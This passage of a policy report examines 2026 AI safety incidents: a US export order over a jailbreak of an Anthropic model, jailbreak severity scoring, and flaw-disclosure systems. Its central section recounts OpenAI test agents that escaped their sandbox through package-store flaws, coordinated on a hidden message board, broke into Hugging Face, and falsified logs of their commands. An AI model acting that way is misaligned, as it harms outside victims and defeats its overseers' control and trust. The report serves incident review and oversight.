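The wish to harden government systems also has little to do with a jailbreak. It would apply equally to a Mythos-level model with perfect safeguards, and no classifier could satisfy it. Officials seem to have had two separate worries, one about Fable's safeguards and one about the release of any model that capable, and they did not say in the letter which one Anthropic had to address. Relations were already bad because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance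 and autonomous weapons. Nothing public shows that this dispute caused the June order, but the lack of stated reasons leaves room to suspect that it did.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic was right that the finding was minor. The government's better complaint is that Anthropic made that judgment itself, despite having a large commercial interest in keeping its new model online, and refused to pause.

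### An export rule for a safety defect

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but the Amazon report was about what Fable would do for anyone who asked in a certain way. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign spy. Axios notes that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore mainly extended that restriction to people in allied countries and foreigners in the United States.

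Some of those people worked at Anthropic. Many of its foreign-born staff needed the models for their jobs, and those who were foreign nationals could not use either version without a licence until 26 June, while the company worked on the repair. Defenders who had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems also lost access to it.

A deployer could be using Fable without knowing it, through an internal tool or an agent that automatically sends requests to Anthropic's newest model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for deployers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises them to trace all these connections, work out which foreign employees could reach the model through them, and keep records of when access stopped.

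The legal basis was doubtful as well. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person worldwide. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's authority.

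Still, the order got results. Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model when officials asked, but 18 days after the letter it had a new classifier that the government had tested, and had made promises about future releases. Voluntary testing offers no comparable way to make a company act when it disagrees with the testers. Export law also let officials act within a day, which most safety regulators could not do.

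But the order only prohibited access. The parties had to negotiate a repair, a standard for it and a test afterwards. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. The episode showed other developers that the government might shut down a model, but not what would lead it to do so.

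Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. It warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. That warning overstates the danger if officials intend to apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos. They have told reporters that this is their intention, but they have not put the limit in a rule.

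### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments need a common measure of how severe a jailbreak is. It drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published the details soon after Fable's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

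The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
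- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

An assessor adds up the scores to reach a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but never lower. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

The table applies the scale to the Amazon finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak, a single prompt that makes a Mythos-level model help with any kind of cyberattack. The scores are illustrative, and Anthropic has not endorsed them.

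| | Amazon finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if weaker models give the same results | 4, the maximum, because it gives expert-level help that no other tool offers |
| Breadth | Low; several vulnerabilities, but one kind of work | Very high; it works for every kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high; the requests take little skill | Very high; it works on the first try |
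| Discoverability | High, if defenders ask such questions anyway | 0 while one trusted tester keeps it secret, full marks once it is online |
| Level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

The Amazon case depends on the first row, capability gain. If an official thought the exploit code gave attackers a little help and scored capability gain at 1, the scoring would continue, and the high marks for ease and discoverability would count towards the total. The scale would have narrowed the argument in June to whether weaker models do as well, which both sides could test, though it would not have ended the argument.

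When a jailbreak's severity is measured by the capability it adds beyond existing tools, its score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score would also drop towards zero if a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the world would have become more dangerous. The measure is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the industry as a whole is creating.

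Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, support the scale. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they point out that developers currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate them. They propose allowing appeals to an independent expert and, eventually, having an outside organisation do the grading.

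The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system, still a proposal, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities.

### Promises to the government

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order meant to handle such models through voluntary cooperation. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security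 Agency identifies using a classified test of hacking ability. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The clearinghouse covers flaws in ordinary software, so it offers no obvious place to report a jailbreak.

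The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement anyway, under different laws.

When the controls ended, Anthropic made commitments that build on the executive order. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and have its staff work alongside them. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and take part in the clearinghouse.

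The promise to share fixes for testing is the most useful of these, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described such a duty in the 2025 collaborations. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it set no deadline for reporting them. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, although it says it wants regulation to impose the same rules on all frontier developers.

Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms as markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. The programme also doesn't cover jailbreaks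 that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs a separate, paid programme for those, with a strict non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risks, because the government had intervened over hacking.

Early access has become normal practice for at least one competitor. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. In July, Kessler gave a reason other companies might cooperate too, which is that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer does not take the executive order's route. The framework is therefore voluntary only in a narrow sense. *Trump, Six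 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of late September is also voluntary.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers, or how a developer could avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models without any change in British law.

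## The outside investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then invited staff from METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. European or Californian law may have required OpenAI to report the incident, but this investigation took place by agreement, and OpenAI set its limits.

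### How the agents got out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

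The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. From 8 July they used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and they left one another messages in the names of Artifactory folders. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own software, to run code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

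### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion in the week of 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but could not notify the developer because it did not know whose model was responsible.

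OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that had begun attacking the company's own systems and were taking control of a research cluster. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

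In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then the intrusion into Hugging Face had been over for six days. OpenAI would probably have made the connection from the stored credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing. But a victim with weaker monitoring might have learned of the attack only when OpenAI called.

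### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour three times before the intrusion. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for each other in Artifactory since 12 May, and by 26 May some had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online when it was not allowed to. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

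On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until their traffic knocked the service offline on 4 July.

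The outage got a fuller response than the misbehaviour had. On 5 July responders found signs that someone had taken over Artifactory. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known route to administrator access blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. The repair had not changed their habit of looking for routes.

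According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents could lead to. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The summary mentions the team that saw the problem in May but omits the June alert, which is more damaging because the people on call for security incidents had identified the message board eight days before their leaders, still unaware of the board, opened an incident.

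The delay also affected the internal research model, which OpenAI was still training while agents had the message board and unapproved internet access. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score, and OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded agents for collaborating through improvised channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more likely to use Artifactory in the same way during the tests. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the old messages but could not undo what the model had learned.

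### The first repairs

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing that let the agents in. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the controls on its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and soon blocked the test from running. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, cut off most of the research environment's network access and removed Artifactory from the environment. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but they found another version on 29 July and shut that down too.

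OpenAI also added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders, which gives them models with fewer restrictions on security work. This at least partly addresses the refusals that had slowed Hugging Face's analysis.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR for an independent audit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for its models to analyse the data.

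On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered:

- which models took part and what instructions they had,
- what the agents did and how they reasoned,
- whether they concealed their actions or worked together, and
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed, a question OpenAI asked to add.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' unusually good access to evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for any further data.

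OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for the investigators. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how an attack worked but was a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had accessed the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

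The agreement excluded almost everything about OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's internal inquiry or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who inside the company knew what, and when.

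OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One cut they note concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

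### What they found

News reports of the incident often give three figures that match the investigators' report: about 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The 70,000 total is partly an estimate. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and they believe the entries they could not classify contain a few thousand more. The 1,200 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

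The agents divided up the work, with one sending out hundreds of assignments. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Those that joined did so mostly because they expected the work to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some refused, and OpenAI's summary quotes a few that called the attack clearly unethical.

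The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI had said the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got each flag, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their score. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed this motive.

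The two reports published on 26 August are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI says it observed agents trying to falsify records of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated, in which an agent made the record show one command while it ran another. These were small, obvious tests, and OpenAI may have had different logs in mind. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the discrepancy.

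The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing. They can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Their basic counts come from large datasets that they checked in several ways. Their explanation of why the agents acted deserves less confidence because it depends more on excerpts that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised.

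### OpenAI's changes

The investigators had agreed not to judge OpenAI's repairs, so the natural way to assess the repairs is to compare the changes OpenAI announced with the failures the two reports describe.

| Failure | What OpenAI says it changed | Stage on 26 August | Confirmation from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Removed Artifactory from the environment; added stronger isolation and separate layers of network control | Emergency limits in place, permanent design under way | JFrog has patched the flaws in its product; none for OpenAI's network controls |
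| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests | Requires such monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests | Requirement in force, wider coverage under way | None |
| Staff saw warnings but let the run continue | Pages staff about severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Alerts working; automatic shutdown and some escalation rules still in development | None |
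| Models cheated on impossible tasks and followed other agents' instructions | Rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping; is building training that teaches distrust of unauthorised instructions | Partly included in the next models | None for the training; a later British test gives reason for doubt |
| The research model had learned dangerous habits | Stopped using the model and locked away its weights | Done | None |

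The repair to Artifactory is the easiest for an outsider to see. Willison (2026) points to JFrog's release notes, which list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. OpenAI says it worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the patches. The patches also protect other organisations that run Artifactory and install the update.

The technical report lists many of the other measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes them as work that OpenAI is still developing or implementing. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, whose job it describes as validating key findings and helping to identify improvements. It does not report that CrowdStrike tested the finished repairs. OpenAI's safety committees reviewed the plans, but they are part of OpenAI, so their approval isn't an independent check that the repairs work.

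OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued and some other research was slowly resuming. The pause was a sacrifice for a company competing with Anthropic and Google, and it went further than any change OpenAI or Anthropic described after the government tests of 2025. OpenAI did not publish a test that the models or the safeguards had to pass before the large run could start, so outsiders can't judge whether it ended the pause for good reasons.

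The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of 27 June most directly, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

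Monitoring may also become less useful as models change. Tomek Korbak, one of the OpenAI researchers who worked on the incident, had been investigating why the reasoning of the company's newer Astra models was harder to monitor. UK AISI's September results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that OpenAI still needs strong containment in addition to monitoring.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

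OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It has not said publicly what the violations were, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

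Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's case did not involve METR. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove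 the access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this within minutes.

Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be accurate. He may have given METR information that OpenAI considered off limits, while believing that his job required it and that no rule forbade it. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was justified without knowing what he shared and what his instructions were. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling details of its security and unreleased models, even when dealing with an investigator it invited. There is no public evidence that the dispute affected the investigation's findings, which had come out five weeks earlier.

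### Depending on the developer's consent

The dispute could hinder future investigations even if OpenAI was right. METR's access improved over the summer because people at OpenAI answered questions, gathered more data and let the investigators return. An employee in the same role now knows that a colleague lost his job and that the colleague believes his conversations with METR were the reason. That employee could reasonably decide to answer only what is asked. Investigators would notice if OpenAI refused a request, but they might never learn of a dataset that nobody mentioned.

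Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They urge the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also ask for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect both sides if OpenAI and its investigators agreed on them before the next incident. But despite its promise, the company could still narrow or end access when the findings are most embarrassing.

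METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents so that they can look further into causes, The Decoder reports. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI did a search of this kind. It found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and it based its new training on those results. Outsiders would need the same records to check whether OpenAI had identified the right cause, but companies can refuse to share them when investigations depend on their consent.

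## Flaws reported by independent researchers

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation. But most people who find a fault in an AI model have only an ordinary account, or the traces an agent left on somebody's website. They also have to find someone at the right company who will read their report. Software companies faced the same problem decades ago and responded with coordinated disclosure, which several groups are now trying to adapt to AI.

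### How software companies handle a reported flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteers who maintain the program. The *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach people who can help fix the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw by reproducing it, and writes a patch. The researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install the patch, or when an agreed deadline passes. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep the flaw secret and never repair it.

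When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can deal with all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, it receives a report, arranges fixes with the affected vendors under a temporary embargo, and then publishes an advisory, so no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

Anthropic follows a timetable of this kind for flaws that it finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens most of the periods for flaws reported from January 2027:

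| | Old policy | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high-severity and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Target for calling in a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

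Anthropic's reason is that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. The deadlines are flexible, however. In November, some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

Confirming a flaw is harder in a model than in ordinary software because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in twenty, an engineer who tries it twenty times has about a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might close the report as a false alarm. A useful report therefore has to state how often the attack worked and on which version of the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the difficulty arises because data, rather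 than a programmer's logic, shapes a model's behaviour, so a flaw can be hard to locate precisely and still be easy to exploit.

Many flaws also have no complete repair. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but nobody knows which numbers in a model to change so that it stops flattering users or deceiving them. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, distinguishes these behavioural flaws from security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Security vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks, and a flaw counts as one only if a specific fix is feasible. Transluce generally gives the developer advance notice of a vulnerability and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to extend the period and the developer is making a real effort. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to give any notice.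 If no fix is likely soon, waiting to publish won't allow time for one, and publishing may help people choose a safer product.

Some flaws are shared by several models. Because developers train their models in similar ways, a jailbreak written for one sometimes works on others. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If a researcher tells only one company, that company may fix its model while its competitors' models remain vulnerable to the same attack. The fix can even increase the risk to competitors if it helps someone work out the attack.

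Flaws are hardest to fix in models with published weights. A developer can release a safer version, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, some of which they have modified by further training. It is still worth telling companies that host such a model, because they can add a classifier in front of it, but private copies stay exposed. The usual argument for publishing a flaw is that users can protect themselves once a patch exists. That argument is much weaker here, and Transluce reserves the right to withhold dangerous details of flaws that nobody can feasibly patch. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of such models are poorly placed to observe incidents. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain between the developer and the user.

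### Proposals from 2025

Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors proposed a system for disclosing AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, developer disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it concerns.

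That September, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, guidance specifically on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently started paying outsiders for jailbreaks, which the two bodies broadly welcomed. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, to look for weaknesses themselves before inviting the public, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique identifier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

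They also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left some of the hardest questions to further research, including how to repair the weaknesses, how to judge their severity without knowing where a model is used, and how companies might cooperate on attacks that transfer between models.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and another group have since built part of the shared infrastructure. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems belong to developers, security coordinators and incident databases, and they differ widely. These are six of them, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

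| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
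| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues found five gaps:

- Many AI researchers didn't know that the reporting channels existed, or which one applied to their flaw.
- Each system defines and classifies flaws differently, so a report written for one doesn't translate easily to another.
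- Most forms ask only for a model's name or leave the rest to free text, though a developer needs to know the version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.
- There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few systems warn people about material that is illegal even to possess, above all sexual images of children, so a well-meaning reporter could commit a crime by attaching the evidence.

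FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form meant to connect these systems rather than replace them. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the normal process stops and the form directs the person to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear.

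The form then produces a report that computers can read and sort. The reporter can choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases and send the report to all of them at once. If the report names a particular model, the software adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients to the list. The reporter can also download the report without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI.

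There is little evidence so far that the form works. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses. They present it as a coordination tool, and it doesn't prepare reports in the format that a regulator such as the AI Office requires. It could plausibly solve the problem of reporting one flaw to five companies, but it can't make any of them reply.

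### What developers have adopted

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI runs a paid programme like Anthropic's, open only to researchers it has accepted who sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, although its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such condition. Researchers bound by these agreements can't be sure they are allowed to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

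Anthropic plans to give software maintainers 30 days before it publishes serious flaws in their software, while people who find the most dangerous flaws in Claude may have to stay silent indefinitely. Some difference is fair, because a published weapons jailbreak could work on other companies' models for a long time. That risk justifies keeping the prompt secret, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that let researchers publish at that level of detail after a fix or a set period.

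Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have vulnerability programmes, they exclude jailbreaks from them. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's fixes after the British and American tests in 2025 support this claim at least in part.

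SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Even Gleave's FAR.AI, which knows whom to contact, finds that developers dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Both accounts come from people who submit reports, and a developer would probably stress how many poor reports it receives.

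Legal protection for researchers has advanced less than the reporting channels. Security researchers look for a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take action against people who test its systems in good faith. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and if a company's security programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover them either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on advanced AI. Transluce's policy puts some pressure on developers by allowing it to skip advance notice to those that offer no safe harbour or have retaliated against researchers.

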